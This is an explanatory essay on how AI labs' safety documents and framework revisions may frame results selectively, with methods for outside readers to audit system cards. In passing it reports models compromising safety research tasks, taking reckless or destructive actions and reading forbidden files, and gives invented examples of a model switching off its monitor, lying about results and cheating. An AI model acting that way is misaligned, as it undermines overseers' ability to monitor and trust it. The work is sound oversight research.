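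Whether so few punishments could matter depends on the amount of training, since a hundred million attempts would include 1,500 punishments. OpenAI kept that amount secret for commercial reasons, and Redwood called it the most important fact missing from the post. OpenAI had tried to make up for the omission with experiments, nearly all of which exposed more attempts to this kind of grading than the training of any released model had. The experiments found little change in the features of reasoning that OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this convincing for those features but wanted similar experiments on whether models stop admitting to bad goals.

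The reviewer also said that the verdict on the post depended on how much readers trusted OpenAI. Readers who gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt would find the post very reasonable. Those who ignored every claim that OpenAI had not backed with evidence would find it somewhat weaker, and those who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure them would not be convinced at all.

OpenAI's summary therefore matched its evidence well, partly because Redwood's review had improved it. The draft lacked information that the reviewer needed to judge key claims, and OpenAI answered all the most important questions before publication. The draft would have matched the evidence less well. Redwood had some reason to be polite, because it also used the review to invite other AI companies to request similar ones, but it still published its doubts and explained exactly what it could not verify.

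### Why chosen cases cannot give a rate

Two or three of the five summaries here could be counted as misleading, but that is weak evidence of how often labs' summaries mislead in general. All five come from the small group that someone outside the lab examined closely, and people don't choose at random what to examine.

Critics tend to write about summaries that annoy them, as the Hot Mess critic did. If labs published 200 summaries and 20 were misleading, critics who wrote about half of the misleading ones and 5% of the fair ones would cover 10 misleading summaries and 9 fair ones. Anyone who studied only those 19 would think that more than half of all summaries mislead, when 10% do.

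Invited reviews can bias the sample in the opposite direction, because a lab may be more willing to show its evidence when the evidence is good. If 60 of the 200 summaries are misleading, and labs invite reviews of 3 of those and 21 of the fair ones, then 12.5% of the reviewed summaries will be misleading, compared with 30% of all summaries. METR and Redwood wrote with the labs' cooperation in three of the five cases, and Apollo was a partner in a fourth. Nobody knows how strong either effect is, so we can't correct for them or assume they cancel out.

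The cases also involve only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they provide no evidence about labs that rarely allow outside review. METR and Redwood each appear twice, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on both the Hugging Face investigation and the review of the accidental grading. If these few reviewers tend to miss the same problems, most of the comparisons could be affected. Comparing two accounts also cannot reveal a result that both leave out, which is a particular risk when the lab and the outside group ran the study together.

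Even a random sample of five summaries would be far too small to estimate how often lab summaries mislead. If two of the five misled, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take a random sample of about 100. Many summaries of labs' internal tests also have no outside account to compare them with.

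## Whether omissions and revisions lean in one direction

One way to avoid picking cases because they look bad is to study every document of a particular kind. Zhu did this for safety frameworks in September 2026. When companies revise their frameworks, they usually publish a changelog or blog post describing what is new. Zhu measured how many of the changes a reader could learn about from that account, and whether changes that loosened a company's commitments were harder to find than changes that tightened them.

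Most earlier research assessed the frameworks at one point in time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also noticed that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and warned that without changelogs outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

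### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, plus nine related documents in which a missing commitment might have reappeared. Only seven of the companies had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver.

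Zhu defined a commitment as any statement that binds a company to a practice, however loosely. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted commitments with no earlier counterpart as additions, and treated a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result.

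Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, listed in its changelog that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- Partially announced: the company named the topic but not the direction or substance. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence", which does not tell readers that the discussions could become less frequent.
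- Silent: the company's account did not identify the change at all. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. In the next version, outside testing was at OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways, because it is debatable whether a vague mention counts:

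strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI announced 18 of the 42 material changes in its revision, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate, which includes the partially announced changes, is therefore 24/42 (57%), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42 (24%).

### What the companies announced

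Across the eight revisions with a published account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. Both rates exclude xAI, which published no account of its four revisions. Counting all 88 material changes in xAI's revisions as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Longer accounts were not clearly more complete. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its largest revision, and explained why it had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not meet its safety requirements. But it did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes, and it did not mention 27 of those 58 at all. One of the 27 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have a lower rate of changes not fully announced,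 though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) loosened a commitment by weakening it, removing it or moving it elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 additions. Counting all of them as making a framework stricter would lower the share to 48%. That is probably too generous, since some additions bind a company only loosely, but the additions do show that the frameworks did not simply shrink.

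Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened if a company loosened one part of it and tightened another. Weakenings are still the majority of changes to existing commitments if these 54 mixed cases are excluded (70%) or all counted as strengthened (about 58%).

Weakening a commitment may be reasonable if it was impractical or badly written. The more important result for selective framing is that the companies described the two kinds of change differently. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The breakdown, which follows from Zhu's counts, shows where the difference comes from:

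| Kind of change | Number | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Companies left weakenings out of their accounts entirely slightly more often than strengthenings (33% against 30%), a gap that could easily be chance. The larger difference was in vague mentions. For example, when Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it removed the example of progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 and referred only to "historical rates". It announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers learned that the definitions had changed, but would probably not have guessed that this one had become less precise.

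### How far the asymmetry can be trusted

Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu wrote the codebook, expected to find silent changes and decided disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. The models that later checked the work were also Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study.

The checking models agreed well on which changes were material and in which direction, but much less on whether a company had announced a change. Two of them scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the asymmetry depends on that distinction.

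The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% during the study, after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings narrowed from 25 percentage points to 18. These corrections weakened the findings, so there is no sign that Zhu biased the coding towards the expected answer. But the strict rate deserves more trust than the lenient one because it changed less.

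The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. If a company weakens three clauses in one section and announces only one of those changes, Zhu's main measure counts two unannounced changes. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%.

The asymmetry is fragile because few of the changes were strengthenings. If all the changes were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, according to a standard test. But changes in the same revision are not independent, because the same people wrote about all of them. Weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, this would happen in at least seven revisions about 4% of the time. However, four of those seven revisions had only two to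 four strengthenings each, and moving one from announced to silent would reverse that revision's result.

Google DeepMind accounts for much of the pooled gap. It fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions, but announced 11 of the 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent on the strict measure, a gap of only six points. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Google DeepMind describes the two kinds of change differently, but weak evidence that companies in general do.

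The 64% also leaves out the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change. Zhu traced one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Judged only by Anthropic's written descriptions, two of the five would count as silent on the strict measure. If the other four revisions were similar, including all five on this basis would lower the overall strict rate only to about 60%, because the redlined revisions were small and Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision.

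A redline can also leave the direction of a change unclear. The one Zhu traced contained 15 edits, six of which were editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five material changes anywhere. For those two, readers could see that the wording had changed but had to work out for themselves whether it was now stricter.

Structural secrecy, in which specialists lose sight of one another's work, can explain many of the omissions. Changelog writers tend to describe the broad themes of a revision, which leaves many individual commitments unmentioned. But this should hide strengthened commitments as often as weakened ones, so Zhu concludes that the asymmetry better fits decoupling, in which an organisation displays rules it does not fully follow. Zhu does not infer that anyone intended the asymmetry.

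The asymmetry is only slight evidence for decoupling, because even an honest writer could describe strengthenings more clearly than weakenings. A company can describe a new, stricter test in one line, while a general rewrite may loosen dozens of clauses that nobody thinks of as separate decisions. Zhu counted all material changes equally, so the study cannot show whether companies were also vaguer about weakenings that mattered as much as the strengthenings they announced. A study could separate these explanations if it graded the importance of each change using people who did not know how the company had described it.

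The study's main figures also leave out changes made between labelled versions. In early 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file that had the same version number. Meta had deleted a few words, which narrowed the framework to exclude models that only matched the most capable existing ones. Someone who had downloaded the earlier file would have had no reason to check for a new one.

### Which tests companies put in launch posts

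Zhu's study covers frameworks, which contain promises, so it provides little evidence about which test results companies publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. The developers highlighted 231 benchmarks, or standard tests, none of which measured safety or bias.

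The gap is striking, but the researchers deliberately left out model cards, where developers usually report such tests, so their finding applies to people who read only the announcements.

Comparing models was also difficult because 63% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in the announcement of just one model. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created. They also described the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of a model's ability to act as an agent.

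A developer that can choose its benchmarks can make an average model look like the best. Suppose two companies' models are equally good, and luck decides which scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. Each company will win on about ten and can truthfully announce those wins. Baack and colleagues could not tell how often this happens, because they recorded only the benchmarks that developers published. Developers may also choose different benchmarks because their products need different tests.

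### Reporting on social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined seven subjects that developers might prefer to avoid: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. They scored 186 release reports by developers and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for detail. The scores were 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results without enough explanation, and 3 for a full account.

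Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for outside studies on these subjects. A developer that left out privacy got a zero, but an outsider who never studied it did not lower the outside average. The scores still show that developers' reports contained very little on most of the seven subjects.

Changes over time are more informative because we can compare developers with their own earlier practice. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests fully for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for Llama 4. A developer that once published such results knows how to produce them, so difficulty alone cannot explain why it stopped.

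Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who develop models. One person at a company said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay". Another said companies reported nothing on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The researchers did not treat these few anonymous interviews as representative, but the interviews are some of the most direct evidence that companies avoid certain subjects because the results could embarrass them.

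The scores measure how much detail a report contains, so a full account gets a 3 whether the results were good or bad. The researchers excluded joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute from the scores because most of those evaluations dealt with other risks.

### Whether the published results support the conclusions

A company can report its results in full and still not explain why they show that a model is safe. In 2025, a critic argued that most of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's reports on dangerous abilities had this problem. The companies published scores and stated that the model fell below a danger threshold, but often did not explain what score would have changed their minds.

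Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet consistently help someone through the key steps of making a biological weapon. It gave results from six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human experts' results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on three simulated computer networks, but did not give Opus 4's score. The predecessor had already broken into two of the three networks.

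The critic also thought that companies made their models look less capable by testing them badly. A company might withhold useful tools or allow only one attempt where a real user could make many. A model that solves a task in 15% of attempts has about an 80% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, though the model was still not dangerous.

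These errors lean in one direction, because weak testing nearly always underestimates what a model can do and so makes it look safer. The cause could be haste or lack of skill, since getting the best out of a model takes effort. Nobody could calculate how large the usual error was, because the critic had admittedly chosen bad examples and most of each company's methods were not public.

Anthropic's reports, at least, have changed since then. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the company treated the model as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The critic's complaint about confident conclusions does not apply well to that statement.

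### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the reporting and did not test the models.

They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on private testing systems, unusually large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They also wrote that Anthropic had reported three declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model was also worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides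 malicious instructions in material the model reads.

The card's executive summary supports only part of this charge. Anthropic said in it that the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse in some ways. It called the model broadly comparable to its predecessors on prompt injection and cited the best result yet on an outside test by the company Gray Swan. The summary left out the British finding on safety research, which appears more than 120 pages later. Anthropic described the model's alignment there as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and slightly behind Mythos Preview, but admitted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

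The British result is the strongest part of the criticism, because a reader of the summary would not expect it. How serious it is depends on the underlying rates, but Simula's published summary gives only the ratio. A sevenfold rise could be from 0.5% to 3.5% or from 10% to 70%. Anthropic did publish the result, so this is at worst selective framing, not suppression.

The researchers also criticised a safeguard, hidden from users, that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic replaced a safeguard against using the model to develop competing AI systems with one that switches the request to an older model. It recorded the change in an itemised changelog at the front of the card, and it now tells users of its apps when a request is switched.

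The centre found similar problems in OpenAI's and Google's cards, but thought Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with rivals and about test questions that had leaked into training data. Because the companies share these problems, one company's plan is less likely to explain the framing, but they all have the same commercial reasons to make their models look good.

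### How labs cite outside findings

None of these studies measured whether labs cite favourable outside findings more often or more prominently than unfavourable ones. Zhu came closest, with a category for commitments about outside testers and auditors, but it contained only 20 changes. Of these, 17 had an account, and 59% of those 17 were silent on the strict measure. The changes also concerned what companies promised to allow, not how they reported what outsiders found.

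In its summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic cited the reassuring results from METR and Gray Swan but not the British institute's unwelcome one, which is the pattern critics expect. But it disclosed in the Mythos 5.1 summary that the model had read forbidden files during an outside test. Two summaries are far too few to show which is more typical.

To measure this properly, researchers would have to start with the outside findings instead of the labs' documents. They could list every finding that outsiders published about a lab's models in a given year, and have people who had not read the lab's documents classify each one as favourable or unfavourable and rate its importance. They would then record whether the lab mentioned each finding, and whether it appeared in the summary or deep in the text. If a lab mentioned 60% of favourable findings and 40% of equally important unfavourable ones, the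 researchers would need about 100 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few labs receive that much outside scrutiny in a year, so the study would probably have to combine several labs or years.

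## How an outside reader can check a safety document

Medical researchers have long dealt with flattering accounts of disappointing drug trials, and outside readers could apply two of their methods to system cards. One method compares the published results with a full record of the trials, and the other uses only the published reports.

### Two methods from medicine

A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse them, and later hand over the results, including raw data. This makes it hard to hide a bad trial from the agency or switch to a more flattering measure afterwards.

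*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's files on 74 trials with 12,564 patients as the full record for 12 antidepressants. The researchers looked for a journal article on each trial and compared its main result with the FDA's verdict. Few articles said which result was the main one, so the researchers used the first drug-placebo comparison in the article.

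| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials appeared positive (94%), but in the full record only 38 of 74 were (51%). Eleven articles made an unsuccessful trial look successful, nine by leaving out the planned main result and two by placing it below a better one. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, though each still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

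Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals openly reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The researchers thought new rules on registering trials publicly had probably played a major role.

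Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, looked for "spin" in published trial reports without using a regulator's file. They started with 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and selected the 72 in which the treatment had made no statistically significant difference to a clearly identified main outcome. Two readers then checked each report using a standard form. They counted as spin any reporting that stressed the treatment's benefits despite this result, or distracted readers from it, whatever the motive.

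Spin appeared in 18% of the titles. It also appeared in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts, compared with 50% of the conclusions and 29% of the results sections in the full text. Abstracts therefore had slightly more spin than the articles they summarised, which is a good reason to check a system card's executive summary first.

Spin also affects experts. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a later experiment in which Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians the abstract of a cancer trial with a nonsignificant main result. A randomly chosen half received a version rewritten to contain spin, and they rated the treatment as more beneficial than the other half did. The clinicians included people who had run trials or written reports of them.

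The first method won't work for AI yet, because outsiders have no file that lists every safety test a lab ran, how it planned to analyse each one and what it found. The second method is easier to adapt, because anyone can read a system card next to the outside reports it draws on. But a card contains many results, and labs often don't say which of them matter most. Boutron and colleagues also looked only at disappointing trials, so they could not tell whether writers played down good results too. A reader who wants to know whether a lab's account leans in one direction has to look for differences from the outside reports in both directions.

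### Before opening the card

The check starts with the lab's safety framework and its previous system card. From these, the reader should list what the new card ought to contain:

- each danger the framework covers, and the threshold for it
- the tests the lab used last time, and how many attempts it gave the model
- the older models, rival models or human experts it used for comparison
- the outside evaluators it worked with.

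The reader then opens the new card and marks each item as present, missing with an explanation, or missing without one. The automated research tests that Anthropic dropped for Mythos 5.1, for example, would count as missing with an explanation.

A reader should list the framework's commitments before reading the new card, because someone who begins with the card will mostly judge what the lab chose to include. The list should come from the version of the framework in force when the lab tested the model, since companies often change their commitments without clearly announcing it.

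### Tracing and coding the differences

Next, the reader collects every finding about the model that the lab attributes to an outside group, and searches for outside reports that the lab does not mention. They then copy the lab's version and the original side by side. This can be slow. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) found details of evaluations scattered across papers, appendices, code repositories and blog posts. A reader with only an hour could trace just the outside findings in the executive summary.

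The reader should trace all the findings, or a random sample, instead of those that look suspicious. A finding that came out after the card is not an omission unless the lab already knew of it. The reader should also check whether the lab could edit the outside report, since the report and the card may agree because the same company approved both.

Each difference then gets one of five codes. The examples here are invented:

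| Code | In the outside report | In the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model switched off its monitor in 6 of 200 runs | No mention of the monitor |
| Demotion | The same finding, in the opening paragraph | The same finding, on page 140 but not in the summary |
| Softer wording | The model lied about its results | The model was sometimes imprecise about its results |
| Changed comparison | The model cheated twice as often as its predecessor | The model cheated less often than a rival |
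| Missing denominator | The model cheated in 6 of 20 long tasks | There were six isolated cases of cheating |

A changed comparison can be hard to spot because both sets of numbers may be correct. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's card for o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, in which the models chose one answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder format in which the models had to pick out every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement.

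This counts as a changed comparison, but it is a weak basis for accusing OpenAI of anything, because the company had said which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. The code identifies how two accounts differ, without assigning fault.

Sometimes the useful comparison is missing. Google DeepMind, for example, reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores without those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests.

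The reader also records whether each difference makes the model look safer or more dangerous in the lab's account than in the original. If neither is clearly true, the difference is neutral. The scale has to be safety, not quality, because the two can conflict. If a lab understates how well its model can hack, the model looks safer but less impressive.

To prevent arguments later, the reader should also decide beforehand how finely to divide the material, so that annoyance at one vague paragraph doesn't lead them to count it as six differences. They should then grade each difference by how much it matters, since otherwise a rounded percentage would count as much as a missing case of sabotage.

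### Scope, redactions and old versions

Some omissions are explained elsewhere in the documents. An evaluator may say that it had only a week with the model, tested an unfinished version, or agreed not to examine certain behaviour. The lab may say that it removed a passage for security reasons. The reader should list these omissions separately, with the reason given and the name of anyone independent who saw the missing material.

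A statement about redactions should at least give enough detail for the reader to apply METR's test of scope. "We have omitted some sensitive details" is too vague, because it could refer to one line of code or an entire unwelcome result. The reader should also check who wrote the statement, because METR's judgement that a cut did not affect its conclusions is better evidence than the same assurance from the lab that made the cut.

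The reader should save copies of the card and the outside reports on the day they come out. If they forget, a web archive may hold earlier copies. Comparing two versions with a program that marks the differences takes a few minutes and would catch a change like Meta's edit to its framework, which the company made without updating the version number. If the lab has added a missing result, the reader should record the omission and the correction, with dates, because people who read the card in its first week saw only the original.

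### Asking the lab

Before publishing, the reader should send the lab the full list of differences, with the passages and page numbers, and ask whether any are wrong. The outside evaluator should get the same list, although a confidentiality agreement may limit what it can answer.

Reed and colleagues followed a similar procedure when they assessed how fully three companies had reported their tests. For most of the tests, two of the researchers first worked separately and wrote down a reason for every judgement. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered its objections before they finished.

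A lab is more likely to object to differences that make it look biased than to ones that make it look harsh on its own model. If the reader changes codes only when the lab complains, the count can move only in the lab's favour. Anthropic's follow-up to its survey about Opus 4.6 had the same weakness. The reader can avoid this by rechecking the undisputed differences just as carefully and publishing both the original and final codes.

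### Testing whether the differences lean one way

Suppose the reader finds 12 differences with a clear direction. Ten make the model look safer than the outside sources do, and two make it look more dangerous. A sign test shows how unlikely a split this uneven would be if each difference were equally likely to go either way.

Twelve tosses can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Ten heads can occur in 66 ways, eleven in 12 ways and twelve in 1 way, so the probability of at least ten heads is

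(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 79/4,096 ≈ 0.019.

The reader doubles this figure because a split of ten to two in the other direction would have been just as remarkable. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. By that convention, the card leans towards making the model look safe.

Turner and colleagues used the same test in their 2008 study. All 12 drugs looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, which gives p = 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

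The test assumes that the items are independent, and they often are not. Seven companies sponsored those 12 drugs. Turner and colleagues warned in their 2022 study that a company's decisions about publishing its trials are probably connected, because companies often have a publication strategy. If we count each company once, the split is seven to none and p rises to 2/128, or about 0.016, which is still fairly strong evidence.

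The invented result is more fragile. Suppose five of the ten flattering differences come from one paragraph, which an employee wrote in a hurry to summarise an outside report. If the reader counts that paragraph as one decision, the split is six to two and p is about 0.29. An honest writer could easily produce that split by chance.

A coin can also be the wrong comparison, because outside evaluators often look for problems and most of what they report may be unfavourable. Suppose 80% of their findings make the model look dangerous, and a lab short of space leaves out 12 findings at random. At least ten of the 12 omissions will then make the model look safer about 56% of the time, even though the lab has no bias. It is therefore better to compare the share of unfavourable findings left out with the share of favourable ones. If the lab left out 10 of 40 unfavourable findings and 2 of 10 favourable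 ones, the rates are 25% and 20%, which are close.

### Why the coder should not know whose text is whose

A coder who expects labs to be biased can create the pattern they are looking for. If one of the ten flattering differences was a borderline case that the coder put on the wrong side, the true split is nine to three and p is about 0.15, so the result is no longer significant.

Readers' expectations also affect which differences they notice. If a card has ten differences that flatter the model and ten that make it look worse, a suspicious reader might spot all ten flattering ones but only two of the others. They would then count a ten-to-two split in a card that is balanced.

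Blind coding deals with the first of these problems. A helper prepares the pairs of passages, removes the names of the lab, the evaluator and the model, and shuffles each pair so that the lab's version comes first about half the time. Two coders separately decide which passage in each pair makes the model sound safer, or whether there is no real difference. The helper doesn't reveal which passages were the lab's until the coders have finished and recorded how often they agreed.

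The helper could also mix in pairs that do not involve a lab, such as an evaluator's full report and its own summary of that report. Any summary loses detail, and these pairs would show how much a summary tends to soften findings when its writer has less at stake. If evaluators soften their own findings as often as the lab does, the pattern can be explained without the lab's commercial interest.

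Blinding won't always work, since a coder may recognise a company's style or remember a well-known result. It also doesn't protect against differences that nobody noticed. The best protection against those is requiring the reader to trace every finding, or a random sample.

A long card could contain hundreds of passages, so a reader might want an AI model to do some of the coding. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their own family of models and score them more favourably. Asking Claude alone to judge an Anthropic card would therefore be a poor choice. A model from another company might have different biases, so it would be sensible to use several models and have a person check a sample of their codes.

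### What reporting standards would add

Much of this work would be easier if labs and evaluators reported the same basic facts every time. STREAM, short for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist of 28 items for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. A report earns one point for each item it fully covers and half a point for each item it partly covers.

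The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose are broader and deal more with the circumstances of an evaluation. Evaluators would describe who they were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the result. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their work.

| Part of the check | What a lab would report under STREAM | What evaluators would report on an audit card |
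|---|---|---|
| Listing what to expect | Which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the lab chose them before the test | Whether and when they will repeat the evaluation |
| Finding changed comparisons | Human scores or another point of comparison, and how the people's test differed from the model's | Why they chose their measures and how to interpret the scores |
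| Reading the scope | The version tested, the safeguards in place and the methods used to bring out the model's full abilities | Their access, time, funding and computing power |
| Judging whether a finding still applies | How the tested version differs in ability from the released one | What changes to the model or its use would make the findings out of date |

STREAM would also help with missing denominators, because labs following it would report the number of questions and test runs. Its most useful rule for tracing is that information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a lab could not earn credit for human scores that appear only in the original paper about a test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the lab can still get credit by showing it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

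Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard, and found that they fell short of it. Sixteen of 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report. But the companies met different criteria, and each did much worse on individual tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro never met more than 5 of 19.

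None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion. The last of these would be especially useful to an outside reader. Boutron and colleagues could recognise spin because they knew which result each trial was meant to produce. If a lab said in advance which results would count as bad news, readers would have a similar standard for judging its conclusions.

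Missing information limits other parts of the check. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, only 7 gave any details of the evaluators' access or resources, and none indicated when its findings would go out of date.

Both standards measure how well people report a test, not how good the test was or how safe the model is. A company could describe a useless test perfectly and get full marks. Under the audit card scoring, evaluators would even earn full marks for review if they admitted that nobody had reviewed their work and explained why. That is reasonable, because readers would know the work was unreviewed, but they could easily mistake a high score for approval.

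STREAM also applies only to tests that a lab mentions. A lab could leave out its most worrying test and still score perfectly on the rest, so readers would need their own list of the tests they expect to see. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which developers satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing something incomplete or selectively positive.

### What the check cannot find

Comparing documents can miss results that a lab never disclosed. Suppose a lab runs 30 tests, six go badly, and it publishes a fully accurate account of the other 24. If the six were new tests unknown to outsiders, the reader would find no differences and might trust the card more than before. The list of expectations helps only if the framework or an earlier card mentioned the missing tests.

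Someone with access to the lab's internal records could look for such tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Official records can also have gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* describes a request for the FDA's public files on six antidepressants. The files omitted the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials in which the drug had shown no significant benefit. A drug company's website had data for four of the nine.

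Finally, the lab's version may be correct even when it seems to be a serious understatement. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gave harmful answers to 30 of 200 questions, and the lab reports 12 in its card. The evaluator's automatic grader may have marked 18 polite refusals as harmful, much as OpenAI's grader did with some of Claude's answers, and the lab may have read the answers and fixed the mistake. The reader would need to see the answers, or hear from the evaluator, to know which figure is right. Until then, the reader should publish the difference as unexplained and leave it out of the count.
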